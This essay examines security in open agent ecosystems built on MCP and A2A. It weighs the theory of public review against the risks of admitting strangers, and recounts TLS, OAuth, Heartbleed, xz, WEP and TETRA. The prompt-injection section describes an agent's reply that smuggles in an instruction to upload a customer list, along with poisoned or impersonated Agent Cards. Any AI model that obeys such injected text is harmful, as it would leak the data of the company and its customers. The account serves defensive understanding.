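# Security in Open Multi-Agent Ecosystems: Public Review and the Wider Attack Surface

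## Open agent ecosystems and the two claims about their security

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, with limited human direction. It might look up an order, write to a database or book a delivery. In an open agent ecosystem, agents and tools from many owners work together through published standards, much as mail servers from different companies exchange email by following the same rules.

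The two most important standards here are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which sets out how an agent finds and uses tools and data sources, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which sets out how an agent finds another owner's agent and hands it work. Before MCP, developers had to write a separate connector for each pair of model and tool. Connecting N models to M tools took N × M connectors, while a shared standard needs only N + M, as Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues explain in *A2ABREAK* (2026). For ten models and fifty tools, that is 60 connectors instead of 500. A2A saves companies the same kind of work when they connect agents to each other.

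People make two claims about the security of open agent ecosystems: that openness makes them safer, because outsiders can read the rules and report mistakes, and that it makes them more dangerous, because strangers can connect. The claims mostly concern different kinds of openness, so they conflict less than they appear to.

### Origins and governance

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released MCP as open source on 25 November 2024. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports that the project adopted formal governance in July 2025 so that anyone could propose changes, and that it joined the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. The foundation operates under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects.

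A2A took a similar route. Google launched it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. IBM's competing Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A in August 2025, and A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August 2026, according to the foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reports that the foundation had by then grown from fewer than 40 members at its launch to more than 250, and that its backers included Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI.

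Both protocols change quickly. MCP names its versions by date, and the current one is 2026-07-28. Its release notice (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes stricter authorization and a redesign that makes every request self-contained. The next version should arrive on 30 March 2027. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) explains that anyone may submit a proposal, but a group of Core Maintainers decides what goes in. During the last month before a release, they will accept only critical security fixes and repairs to defects that block the release. A2A reached version 1.0, its first stable specification, in March 2026. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, warns that almost everything in the 2025 guides is now wrong in its details. Security findings may likewise hold for one version but not the next.

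The two protocols also differ a good deal in use. Soria Parra and Delimarsky count more than 700 million downloads of MCP's developer kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026. Automated rebuilds inflate such counts, but this one is still very large. For A2A, the foundation cites more than 150 supporting organisations and production use at companies such as Huawei. But endorsing a standard takes a company very little effort, and Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, puts actual use at only 5 of 22 AI firms. Given these figures, we should expect far more field evidence about MCP than about A2A.

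### One request, step by step

Suppose a furniture maker's agent has to get forty chairs to a customer in Lyon. It must check the stock, find a haulier and arrange the transport.

The agent checks the stock through MCP. The application that runs the agent is the host, and it starts one client for each tool server it uses. The stock server returns a list of its tools, each with a name and a plain-language description. The model reads the descriptions, picks a tool and fills in the arguments. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host controls which servers may connect, enforces consent and keeps the full conversation. No server should be able to read the whole conversation or see into another server.

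At this point the furniture maker is trusting that the tool does what its description says. It has good evidence for an internal tool, because its own staff wrote the tool and can read the code, but for a stranger's tool it may have only the stranger's word. A tool can carry a label saying that it only reads data, but the label is a hint, and clients must treat it as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) project's post on these labels. The November 2025 specification, quoted by gkanellopoulos in *Tool Metadata Poisoning*, states that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level," so enforcement falls to whoever builds and configures the host.

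Next the agent needs a haulier. A haulier that uses A2A publishes an Agent Card, a file at a fixed place on its website that lists its agent's identity, skills, address and login requirements. The furniture maker's agent fetches and reads the file. The encrypted web connection gives some evidence that the file came from whoever controls the haulier's domain, but the contents are the haulier's own claims about itself. Lotfi and colleagues describe the card as the sole trust anchor for everything that follows.

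The haulier may sign the card, though A2A does not require it. Two texts from the same foundation differ on how much a signature proves. The announcement of A2A's move says that signed cards provide "cryptographic identity verification". In the second part of the developer guide, Ghumare writes that signing protects the card's integrity but does not settle identity. Ghumare's account is more accurate. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card since the holder of some key signed it, which helps only if the reader already knows whose key it is and has reason to trust the owner. It does not show that the haulier can deliver chairs to Lyon. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* adds that a client still needs a policy on which signers it accepts and what happens when one of them revokes a key.

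The agent then logs in by a method that the card names, such as an access token or a certificate, which gives the haulier evidence about the furniture maker. But the login covers only one hop. If the haulier's agent passes the paperwork to a freight broker's agent, making a delegation chain, the broker sees the haulier's login but has no protocol-level proof of who started the job. Engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, found a related gap when they put three specialist agents behind A2A. They would still choose A2A again, but they report in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* that the protocol does not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough information about an answer's source for a second person to check it.

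Finally, the agent sends its message. The haulier's agent can answer at once or open a task, which gets an identifier and moves through states such as working, input required and completed. It returns any output as an "artifact", which here might be a booking confirmation. The furniture maker cannot watch the work. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes "opaque execution" a guiding principle, meaning that agents cooperate without showing each other their plans, memory or tools. This protects trade secrets and lets very different systems work together, but it also leaves the message from the haulier's agent as the only evidence of a booking. A2A does not provide an independent check, so a careful company would confirm the booking another way, such as through a tracking system or a phone call.

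Lotfi and colleagues distinguish sharply between MCP servers, which they describe as subordinates under the host's full control, and A2A agents, which they describe as independent peers. "Full control" seems too strong for a server that another company runs. The host decides whether to call the server and what to send it, but can't control what happens on the server. In that respect, a stranger's MCP server is similar to a stranger's agent.

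### Prompt injection

All of these steps give a language model outside text, which creates a problem that logins and signatures do not address. The model receives the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, tool descriptions, tool results and messages from other agents as one sequence. Developers put markers around these parts and train the model to give the operator's text more weight, but which instructions it follows still depends on how it interprets the text. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider exploits this by writing text that the model treats as an instruction when it should treat it as data.

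Older software had a similar weakness. Attackers typed database commands into web forms, and poorly written programs ran them. Programmers reliably prevented this by sending the command and the typed-in values to the database separately, so that a value could never become a command. Today's language models have no such separation, so training can make prompt injection rarer but can't rule it out.

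In the chair example, the haulier's agent could return a booking number along with a sentence saying that new customs rules require the sender's agent to upload its customer list to a certain address before collection. The login, task identifier and message format could all be valid. If the furniture maker's model treats this as a step in the job, and has one tool that reads the customer list and another that sends files, it will send the list to that address. Without those tools, the same sentence would do much less harm.

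Simply filtering out instructions won't work, because agents in A2A are supposed to ask each other for things. A task can pause until the client supplies a missing address, a document or an approval, and a hostile request can look exactly like an honest one. Requests for authorization can also travel up a delegation chain. Ghumare notes that every agent in the chain can read a credential sent back the same way, so credentials should go through a separate channel.

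The hostile text can arrive in an Agent Card, before any work begins. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, has described two ways to abuse these cards, which Ghumare summarises. In one, the attacker impersonates a trusted agent by copying its card and changing only the address, so that work goes to the wrong place. In the other, the attacker hides instructions in the card's descriptions and examples, which then enter the client's prompt. Ghumare notes that a client using an unverified card is relying on a URL chosen by a stranger.

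The haulier does not have to be dishonest either. Its agent may have read a poisoned web page and be passing the instruction along. The furniture maker would then receive an attack from the haulier even though it had correctly identified it as a reputable firm.

### Four meanings of "open"

The word "open" has at least four meanings in this field. A published specification is one that anyone may read. Open source code, such as the developer kits for MCP and A2A, is code that anyone may read, change and reuse. Under shared governance, no single company decides how the standard develops. Under open admission, anyone may add an agent, tool or package without prior approval.

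A system can have some of these without the others. For its first year, MCP had a published specification and open code but was still Anthropic's project. The foundation's director, Mazin Gilbert, told Axios that there is "a big difference between an open protocol and open standard". His concern was a neutral home and parts that work together, which do not determine who may connect.

Open admission is the easiest of the four to separate from the rest. The A2A Protocol documentation on discovery allows direct configuration, in which a company gives its agents a fixed set of known partners, and recommends it for stable relationships. A company that does this and accepts no other connections uses a public specification in a closed network. Conversely, a platform could let anyone with an email address upload an agent while keeping its protocol and code secret, which would admit strangers without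 allowing public review.

Ecosystems also differ in how they admit agents. IETF's *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many internet standards, distinguishes agents that a system finds through fixed settings before a task from agents that it searches for during the task. When a system searches during the task, a model may start working with an unknown agent without anyone monitoring it. A2A leaves this choice to its users. It has no standard registry, so whether a network restricts which agents can join depends on how its operators set it up.

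The claimed benefit of public review depends mainly on the published specification and the open code, since reviewers read these. Governance matters too, though less, because someone has to accept and release fixes. The danger from strangers depends mainly on open admission, which gives attackers a way to put an agent, a tool or a piece of text in front of a victim. Publishing the specification also adds some risk, because attackers can read it and may find a flaw before a friendly reviewer does.

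Public review of a protocol also can't establish whether the parties who use it are trustworthy. A reviewer could read every line of A2A and its developer kits and learn nothing about the haulier's agent, its model or its instructions.

### The two claims

Stated loosely, neither claim can be proved wrong, because someone can say after any outcome that openness helped or that it hurt. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) offers a better model by testing a specific suspicion, that MCP was risky because it does not require a check that binds a tool to its rightful provider. The paper measured how often a call ran the wrong provider's tool when an agent had several servers connected, under several rules for choosing among them. A rate near zero would have been evidence against the suspicion.

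The review claim, in that spirit, says that when a specification and its code are public, serious flaws get found and repaired sooner, or do less damage first, than in a comparable closed system. Several findings would count against it:

- serious flaws that sat in public text for years before anyone noticed
- reports from outsiders that maintainers left alone
- fixes that existed but never reached the installed software
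- closed systems of similar age and use with an equal or better record

The number of published flaws is a poor measure of security by itself. Open projects are easier to inspect and report on, so they may show more flaws because more people review them, while a short list for a closed system may only mean that nobody outside could check. When many systems depend on the same component, a situation called a monoculture, the damage a flaw can do matters more than the number of flaws, because a single flaw can harm all of those systems and a single repair can help them all.

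The admission claim is that letting anyone add agents, tools or packages leads to attacks that prior approval would have prevented, and that these attacks can spread to participants who never dealt with the attacker. The claim would be weaker if networks that vet their members suffered as much harm as networks that don't. It would also be weaker if most injected text came from ordinary emails and web pages, which agents in closed networks read too, or if narrower permissions and better isolation reduced harm just as much without requiring approval. A marketplace that admits everyone will often have more users, and so more victims, than one that doesn't, so the comparison should use the rate of harm among similar users and estimate how much of that harm approval would have stopped.

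## What theory says about public review and shared components

The belief that scrutiny makes a system safer goes back to nineteenth-century military codes, and its best-known statements are more limited than people usually assume.

In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, was that a cipher's design must not need to be secret and should cause no trouble if the enemy captures it. Only the key, which is short and easy to change, has to stay secret. An army that follows the principle can still keep its design secret, and Kerckhoffs did not claim that publishing a cipher makes it stronger.

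Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the same thinking to computer systems in 1975. Under their principle of open design, which Shostack quotes in *Friday Star Wars*, protection should depend on keys or passwords, never on the attacker's ignorance. Many people can then examine the mechanism without weakening it, and a sceptical user can check a system before relying on it. Open design makes review safe but doesn't guarantee that anyone will do it. An opposing principle in the same paper, "least common mechanism", which Wagner lists in *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems*, is to minimise the parts that users share.

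Eric Raymond's "Linus's law", named in the late 1990s after the founder of Linux, is the claim that given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow. Raymond meant that with enough testers and developers, somebody will soon notice any given problem and somebody will see how to fix it. This prediction can fail for security flaws. People often notice an ordinary bug because it crashes the program, but a security flaw can sit in code that works perfectly until someone attacks it. According to the Linux Documentation Project, Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell, saw "no reason to believe" that the many eyes would find the bugs that matter for security. He also thought that bugs in code were not attackers' main way in. This second point applies well to agents, because a booking confirmation containing a hostile instruction can pass through flawless code.

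### Anderson's equivalence result

Opponents of open source argued that attackers can read the code too. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, showed in 2002 that under certain assumptions openness helps attackers and defenders equally. He published the result in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* and later explained its limits in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*.

His argument starts from software testing. Suppose a program has many bugs, and bug i has a small chance Eᵢ of causing a failure in any one random test. The chance that nobody has found it after t tests is about e^(−Eᵢt), so the easy bugs go early and the hard ones linger. Adding up the contributions of all the surviving bugs gives the chance that the next test fails, which over a wide range of t is roughly

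E ≈ K/t

where K depends on the quality of the original code. Doubling the testing only halves the failure rate. A program that should run for 10,000 hours between failures needs something like 10,000 hours of testing first.

Suppose the vendor hides the source code, and this makes every bug λ times harder to find. If the testers had the source, an attacker who arrives after testing succeeds λ times less often, so the failure rate drops to K/(λt). This is the intuition behind secrecy. But if the testers also worked without the source, they found only as many bugs in t hours as they would have found with it in t/λ hours. The failure rate is then (1/λ) × K/(t/λ), which is K/t again. With λ = 5, a bug that took 10 minutes to find now takes both the defender and the attacker 50.

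Anderson considered the objection that a closed product should have an edge because the vendor's staff can read the source and outsiders can't. He replied that a few dozen paid testers soon matter little compared with tens of thousands of outside users, even if λ is as high as 100. That was reasonable when he wrote it, but it is less convincing for a company that can run cheap automated review over its private code, because the company's own effort may then exceed that of outsiders.

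The proof also assumes that bugs are numerous and independent, and that people find them at random and fix them at once. Anderson never thought real systems met these conditions. He compared his theorem to one in economics under which every well-behaved auction raises the same revenue on average. Real auctions raise very different sums, and the economic theorem is useful because it directs attention to why they differ.

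### What breaks the symmetry

Patch delay may matter most. Anderson cites a finding that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating system the eighth time customers reported them. Customers also delay installing patches, often sensibly, because an update can stop a critical system from working. At the time, most network attacks used flaws for which a patch already existed. Delay is a particular problem for open projects because a fix to public code shows every attacker where the flaw was, while a closed vendor can sometimes hide a fix in a routine update.

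Reviewers' motives also differ, and hostile testers find more than paid evaluators do. In the early 1990s, Sky encrypted the channel that carried *Star Trek*. Students in Germany could no longer watch it legally, so they worked hard to break the encryption. Volunteers generally fix what annoys them, so they may give little attention to dull code such as device drivers, even though a hostile government may examine it closely.

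The attacker also needs only one flaw. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which would take about a billion hours of testing to find. A tester will find one of them about every thousand hours. A defender who tests for a million hours will remove around a thousand bugs, but the chance that these include the one the attacker finds is only about 0.1%.

Obscurity can leave many flaws to be discovered at once, because similar flaws tend to come to light together. For some twenty years, few people outside the payments industry looked at the processors that protect cash-machine PINs. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many more soon followed, and the technology became largely ineffective. New code is also a problem because it has had the least testing. MCP and A2A have both gone through major revisions within the past year, so much of their current text and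 code has had little testing.

Coordinated disclosure is meant to give defenders an advantage. A researcher tells the vendor privately and publishes after a fixed period, which gives the vendor both a head start and a deadline. Anderson warns that little may get done without the deadline, and even with one he saw a vendor spend its entire grace period arguing about which department was to blame. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) reports that CERT/CC, which mediates between researchers and vendors, allowed 45 days. It also describes a model by Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan in which no disclosure policy can guarantee that every affected vendor will release a patch when a flaw affects several of them, as a flaw in a shared protocol can.

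### Whether finding flaws reduces harm

All of this assumes that it is good for honest people to find flaws. Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), doubted it. Imagine a researcher who finds a flaw that nobody else knows about. If she reports it, the vendor publishes a patch, attackers learn of the flaw from the patch, and they break into machines whose owners have not updated. Call the cost of those attacks A. If she keeps quiet, there may be no attacks at all. But with probability p a criminal finds the same flaw, exploits it in secret at an extra cost B, and the flaw eventually becomes public anyway. Reporting reduces the expected harm only if

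p(A + B) > A.

If secret attacks do as much damage as public ones, p has to be above 50%.

Rescorla thought p, the chance that someone else would find the same flaw, was usually tiny. He examined 1,391 flaws found between 1997 and 2002 to see whether discovery was reducing the number left to find. On the most favourable reading, half of a program's flaws were found in about two and a half years. But the number remaining might not have been falling at all, in which case two people searching the same program would hardly ever find the same flaw. He applied his argument only to routine reports of familiar kinds of flaw, not to research into new kinds.

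A reader objected on a mailing list that different people do tend to find the same bugs, and Rescorla agreed that the question was open. Ozment then looked for such cases. Of the 182 flaws for which Microsoft credited outside reporters in its 2002–2004 bulletins, at least 14 (about 1 in 13) had two or three independent finders. He also found signs that the number of undiscovered flaws in one release of the OpenBSD operating system was falling, though later work with more data showed a slower decline.

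Ozment's count shows that p, the chance of rediscovery, is not negligible, but it doesn't show that reporting is worthwhile. With p at 1 in 13, secret attacks would have to do twelve times as much harm as public ones. But he could count only reported rediscoveries made while Microsoft was preparing a patch, so the true figure over a flaw's whole life must be higher. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* describes a study of a private stockpile of flaws in which outsiders had found 5.7% after one year and 40% over fourteen years. At 40%, secret attacks would need to do only one and a half times as much harm as public ones.

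The rediscovery rate also varies by product and over time. *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) used records from several vendors and an open source library. According to Naked Security, it reported that the share of flaws in Google's Chrome browser with more than one finder was 2% in 2009 and 19.1% in 2016. Dave Aitel, a former NSA researcher, told CyberScoop that the data could not support such broad conclusions. Many of the flaws seemed to come from fuzzing, a basic technique that feeds a program malformed input, and may be a poor guide to the flaws that skilled attackers hoard.

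Ozment lists the use of similar tools as one likely cause of rediscovery. If researchers and criminals now search with the same few AI models, p is probably higher than in any of these data sets, which strengthens the case for finding and fixing flaws. Rescorla himself noted that automatic updates would reduce A. A company that runs its own A2A agent can fix it in one place, but a flawed MCP server installed on thousands of laptops stays flawed on each one until its owner updates it.

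### When disclosure helps

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) started from two slogans that can't both be right everywhere: "there is no security through obscurity" and "loose lips sink ships". He considered separately how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, which gives four cases.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
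| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military secrecy | Information sharing |

In Swire's account, secrecy works best against an attack that can happen only once. Soldiers who walk into a hidden trap can't try again, but attackers can test mass-market software at home as often as they like, so its hidden defenses soon lose their effect. Disclosure is also more useful when the defenders are many strangers, because no private channel reaches all of them and no commander can order them to patch.

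Open agent protocols meet that condition almost by definition. Every developer who builds a client needs the specification, so it could never realistically be kept secret, and restricting it to members would only keep out attackers who couldn't join. But publishing a company's own settings, such as which payments its agent approves without asking a human, would help a thief and bring the company very little useful review.

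In *Security & Obscurity* (2004), a mailing-list exchange with Swire, Aitel objected that an attacker can run any program as many times as necessary. Swire answered that an attacker can't do this when the program runs on somebody else's machine and access is limited. Both cases occur among agents. Anyone can download an open source MCP server and attack it in private, but a haulier runs its A2A agent on its own computers, where it can limit and log the attempts. The haulier loses much of that advantage if its agent answers every stranger. The Shostack + Friends Blog argued that Swire's model depends on how much an attacker learns from each attempt, and that defenders who underestimate this will make bad decisions.

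### The monoculture argument

A component that reviewers have improved attracts more users, and each new user adds to the damage that a remaining flaw can do. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) made this argument about Microsoft Windows, which had 94% of US consumer sales in its category in 2002, by the paper's figures. The paper was published by a trade association that had already warned against Microsoft's dominance, but the reasoning doesn't depend on anything specific to Microsoft. Backup machines protect against random faults, because two machines rarely break at the same moment, but not against an attack that works on every machine of the same kind. Geer added in *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003) that each captured computer turns from victim into attacker, and that such an attack spreads most easily when all the machines are alike.

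Dave Aucsmith replied in the same article that diversity costs money. Airlines standardise their fleets to make them cheaper to run and maintain, rather than buying as many types of aircraft as possible in case one has a design defect.

Schneier, one of Geer's co-authors, later partly changed his mind. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he pointed out that the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because computers with the same software still differ in their firewalls, settings and patches. He also thought that experts could protect one system better than ordinary administrators could protect two, and that using two systems is little better than using one, whereas potatoes have hundreds of varieties. A mixed network even gives an attacker more places to start. Bradner (2004) called the worry about monoculture "accurate but irrelevant".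 He granted that a firm with ten unrelated operating systems would lose only about a tenth of its machines to any one attack, but doubted that anyone could find more than three such systems.

The effect of shared software on security depends on the kind of attack. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reports on a workshop that Schneider and Ken Birman held for the US Air Force, which planned to give all its desktops the same software. They concluded that uniformity protects against configuration attacks, which exploit a careless setup, because experts can prepare one setup properly. It makes technology attacks worse, because these exploit a flaw in the software itself, which every machine then shares. Variety can hurt against trust attacks, which exploit trust between machines, because one weak machine may give an attacker access to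 the rest.

Birman and Schneider wanted to keep the uniform software but have each computer automatically arrange its memory differently, so that an attack written for one copy fails on another. This would only partly protect agents. The technique did not cover interpreted languages, in which developers write much agent software. Rearranging memory also does not change how a language model interprets a sentence, so an injected instruction that works on one agent may well work on others that use the same model.

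A shared protocol is an unavoidable monoculture, as Schneier says of the internet's standards. Companies can write different implementations of MCP, so a coding error in one need not appear in the others, but a mistake in the specification will appear in all of them.

### The connector arithmetic

A shared standard can improve security without any extra reviewers, because it leaves fewer components to review. In the earlier case of ten models and fifty tools, 60 adapters to a shared standard replace 500 private connectors. Suppose the whole ecosystem has 500 days of expert review available. That allows one day for each private connector, or more than eight for each adapter. Under Anderson's K/t, an adapter's failure rate is then about 12% of a private connector's. Each link between a model and a tool depends on two adapters, one at either end, so the failure rate per link is about 24% of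 the rate with a private connector. This is a rough guide at best, because Anderson's formula is for large programs with many bugs.

The drawback of a shared component is that its users fail together. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten firms either each build their own connector, each with a 5% chance of a critical flaw, or all use one well-reviewed connector with a 1% chance. Assume that every critical flaw leads to a breach.

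| | Ten private connectors | One shared connector |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of firms breached | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one firm falls | 40% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fall together | about 1 in 10 trillion | 1% |

Any single firm is better off with the shared connector. An insurer or a government may prefer private connectors, because ten simultaneous breaches can do more than ten times the damage of one if the firms would normally cover for each other. With these numbers, private connectors are the better choice once a joint breach does more than fifty times the damage of a single one.

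The advantage also depends on someone reviewing the shared connector. If nobody does and its risk stays at 5%, the expected number of breaches is still 0.5, but there is now a 5% chance that all ten firms are breached at once.

However, private connectors are rarely as independent as those in the example, because programmers copy the same sample code and use the same libraries. If a fifth of each firm's 5% risk comes from one copied piece of sample code, then all ten private connectors are also breached together 1% of the time, and the expected number of breaches is still about 0.5. In that case, private connectors no longer have their main advantage, but they are still riskier.

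Attackers also search harder for a flaw that would let them reach ten firms instead of one, so the shared connector's 1% may rise as more firms adopt it. Freedom to Tinker (2004) called the extra risk of using a common product the "monoculture penalty".

These arguments depend on how many qualified people read the code, how quickly users install repairs, and how much supposedly separate products have in common. Theory can't supply those numbers. Anderson suggested studying programs that had split into an open and a closed version, since both would start with the same flaws. Even with good numbers, the theoretical models would only partly cover agent security, because they all treat a flaw as something people can find and then remove, and nobody can yet remove a language model's vulnerability to prompt injection that way.

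## What public review found in earlier open and closed protocols

Earlier protocols provide some measurements that theory can't, such as how long flaws stayed in public text and how quickly users installed the repairs. Public review has had mixed results. Reviewers caught errors in one major protocol before anyone depended on it, but a simple mistake in widely used open code went unreported for two years.

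### Review before and after adoption

Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. Version 1.3 went through 28 drafts before its adoption in 2018, and *It Takes a Village* (2025) describes the work on TLS as a success story of formal analysis. Researchers turned several drafts into mathematical models and used software to search them for attacks. The team that modelled draft 18 accounted for known weaknesses and some previously unpublished ones. Researchers modelling draft 21 found a behaviour that weakened authentication in some implementations. According to *Security Analysis of the Consumer Remote SIM Provisioning Protocol* (2022), analysis of the candidate standards led to changes in the protocol, which were easy to make because nobody yet had to update a running system.

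Much of this work used symbolic models. *LURK-T* (2025) explains that these models assume the encryption itself can't be broken. Software then checks whether an attacker who controls the network could still learn a secret or pose as someone else by recombining messages. This finds errors of logic but can't reveal a weak cipher. Researchers need a different kind of proof for that, which they usually write by hand. A model can also be incomplete, as with one model of draft 20 that ignored some of the encrypted messages in the opening exchange.

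Publishing a protocol does not guarantee this sort of attention. The Needham–Schroeder protocol of 1978 started academic research on the subject. Its public-key version is only a few messages long, but Gavin Lowe did not publish his attack on it until 1995.

OAuth 2.0 received its first extensive formal analysis in 2016, four years after the standard was published, when billions of people could already log in with it. OAuth lets a user give one website limited access to an account at another without sharing a password. It is also behind many "log in with Google" buttons, and MCP's authorization rules build on it. Earlier research had mostly looked for mistakes in particular products or used models that left out much of what browsers do. *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0* (Fett, Küsters and Schmitz, 2016) modeled redirects, cookies, scripts and dishonest participants,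 with all four modes of OAuth running at once.

Researchers trying to prove that OAuth was secure found four attacks. In the most serious, the mix-up attack, a site accepts logins through two identity providers, one honest and one run by an attacker. When a user picks the honest provider, the attacker interferes with the connection so that the site records the attacker's provider instead, while the user still logs in at the honest one. The site then sends the resulting login code to the attacker's provider to redeem it, and the attacker can use the code to impersonate the user. Every honest party has followed the standard, so a reviewer who read only one company's code would probably miss the problem. The fix is for each provider to include its name in its reply and for the site to check that name.

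In another attack, an identity provider accidentally forwards the user's password to the site. The remaining two can log a victim in under the attacker's name, or make a site use the attacker's data instead of the victim's. Fett and his co-authors confirmed all four on real implementations, and the responsible working groups agreed that the standards needed changes. They proved that OAuth, with the fixes in place, met their definitions of authorization, authentication and session integrity. The proof assumes that sites follow the recommended practices. It does not cover OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth that was also vulnerable to the attacks.

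The fixes took much longer to become settled advice. A separate standard for the provider's name came out in 2022. In January 2025, nine years after the analysis, Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues gathered the lessons into one document, RFC 9700, *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*. Fett was a co-author. RFC 9700 also advises against some of OAuth's original modes because they are less secure or even insecure. By December 2025, Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues had already drafted an update, *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice*, to cover threats that researchers had found since. Careful companies could apply the fixes as early as 2016, but a developer who read only the original standard would not have known about them.

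### Heartbleed and xz

Heartbleed was a coding error in OpenSSL, the open source library that many web servers use for TLS. It affected a feature called the heartbeat, in which one computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the message back to show that it is still there. OpenSSL did not check the stated length. An attacker could send almost nothing, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever came next in the server's memory, which could include passwords or the server's private key. The fix added a check that discards any request whose stated length is longer than the message.

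The flawed version of OpenSSL came out on 14 March 2012. Neel Mehta of Google found the error on 21 March 2014, the security firm Codenomicon found it independently twelve days later, and OpenSSL released the repair on 7 April. Two discoveries so close together, after two years with no report, are some evidence against Rescorla's view that rediscovery is usually very rare, though one case can't settle the question.

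Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimated in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that 24–55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable when the news broke. The range is wide because many sites had patched before the team's first scan. The team calculated the upper figure by multiplying the 60% of sites that still had the heartbeat feature two days later by the 91% of those that ran affected server software. For the lower figure, it used older records to count sites with TLS features that had arrived in the same OpenSSL release as the heartbeat feature. Netcraft found the feature switched on at 17.5% of sites in its survey, which was not limited to popular ones.

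Anyone could have read OpenSSL's code, and Durumeric and colleagues think a code review would probably have caught the Heartbleed error. They note that OpenSSL received negligible support although most websites depended on it. In Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security*, Jim Zemlin, head of the Linux Foundation, said of the major open source flaws of that period that "the eyeballs weren't really looking". The foundation announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative after Heartbleed.

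All of the top 100 sites were safe within 48 hours, but attackers had begun scanning within 22 hours. Among the top million, 11.5% of encrypted sites were still vulnerable after two days, and 3.1% were in early June. Traffic records from four networks showed no attacks before disclosure, though attackers could have been active elsewhere.

Patching also did not protect sites whose private keys attackers had already copied. Of the popular sites that were still vulnerable two days after disclosure, 73% installed the patch within the next month, but only 10% replaced their certificates. Of those that replaced them, 14% kept the same private key, so the new certificate gave them no added protection. Dumitraș (2014) found that more than 87% of vulnerable certificates had still not been revoked three weeks after disclosure.

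Durumeric and colleagues then randomly split the contacts for the remaining vulnerable networks into two groups and emailed one group first. After eight days, 39.5% of the contacts in that group had begun patching, against 26.8% in the group not yet emailed. Direct notification therefore increased patching, even after weeks of worldwide publicity. Random assignment makes this finding stronger evidence than the rest of the Heartbleed story. Several operators explained that they had meant to patch everything but had missed some machines.

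The xz backdoor of 2024 was deliberate. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent about two years contributing useful work to xz Utils, an open source compression package found in most Linux systems, and became a co-maintainer. Version 5.6.0, released on 24 February 2024, contained hidden code that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected servers through their remote login service. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer. He traced the delay to xz and reported the backdoor publicly on 29 March, 34 days after the release. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, but not their stable versions.

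Freund could trace the backdoor because the software was open, but he started looking because he noticed the delay. A more efficient backdoor might have lasted much longer. Jia Tan had also put part of the attack only in the packaged release, not in the public repository that reviewers normally read. The incident also weakens the case for prior approval, because the project had approved this contributor on the strength of two years of good work.

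### WEP and TETRA

Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), standardised in 1997, was the first encryption scheme for Wi-Fi. Anyone could obtain the specification, but few cryptographers outside the committee examined it before adoption. WEP encrypted each packet with a shared key and a 24-bit number that was supposed to vary. There are only about 16.8 million such numbers, so if a device picks them at random, there is an even chance of a repeat after about 4,800 packets, which a busy network sends within seconds. Two packets with the same number are encrypted with the same stream, so an eavesdropper can cancel it out and start to recover both messages.

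Researchers published this problem and several others in 2000 and 2001, and by August 2001 Fluhrer, Mantin and Shamir had shown how to recover the key itself. An interim replacement for WEP followed in 2003 and a full one, WPA2, in 2004. Old equipment stayed in use, and thieves who broke into the retailer TJX's systems from 2005 exploited a shop's weakly protected Wi-Fi and stole tens of millions of card numbers. Publishing a protocol achieves little when experts read it only after manufacturers have built it into their products, as happened with WEP.

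TETRA is a radio standard from the 1990s that police forces and emergency services use in many countries. ETSI, the European body responsible for it, published most of the standard but kept the encryption algorithms secret, and manufacturers had to sign a confidentiality agreement to see them. Midnight Blue, a Dutch security company, extracted the algorithms from a radio, reported its findings to the Dutch authorities in 2021 and made them public in 2023. One cipher, TEA1, takes an 80-bit key, but a step inside the algorithm reduces it to 32 bits. An ordinary computer can try all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible 32-bit keys in about a minute.

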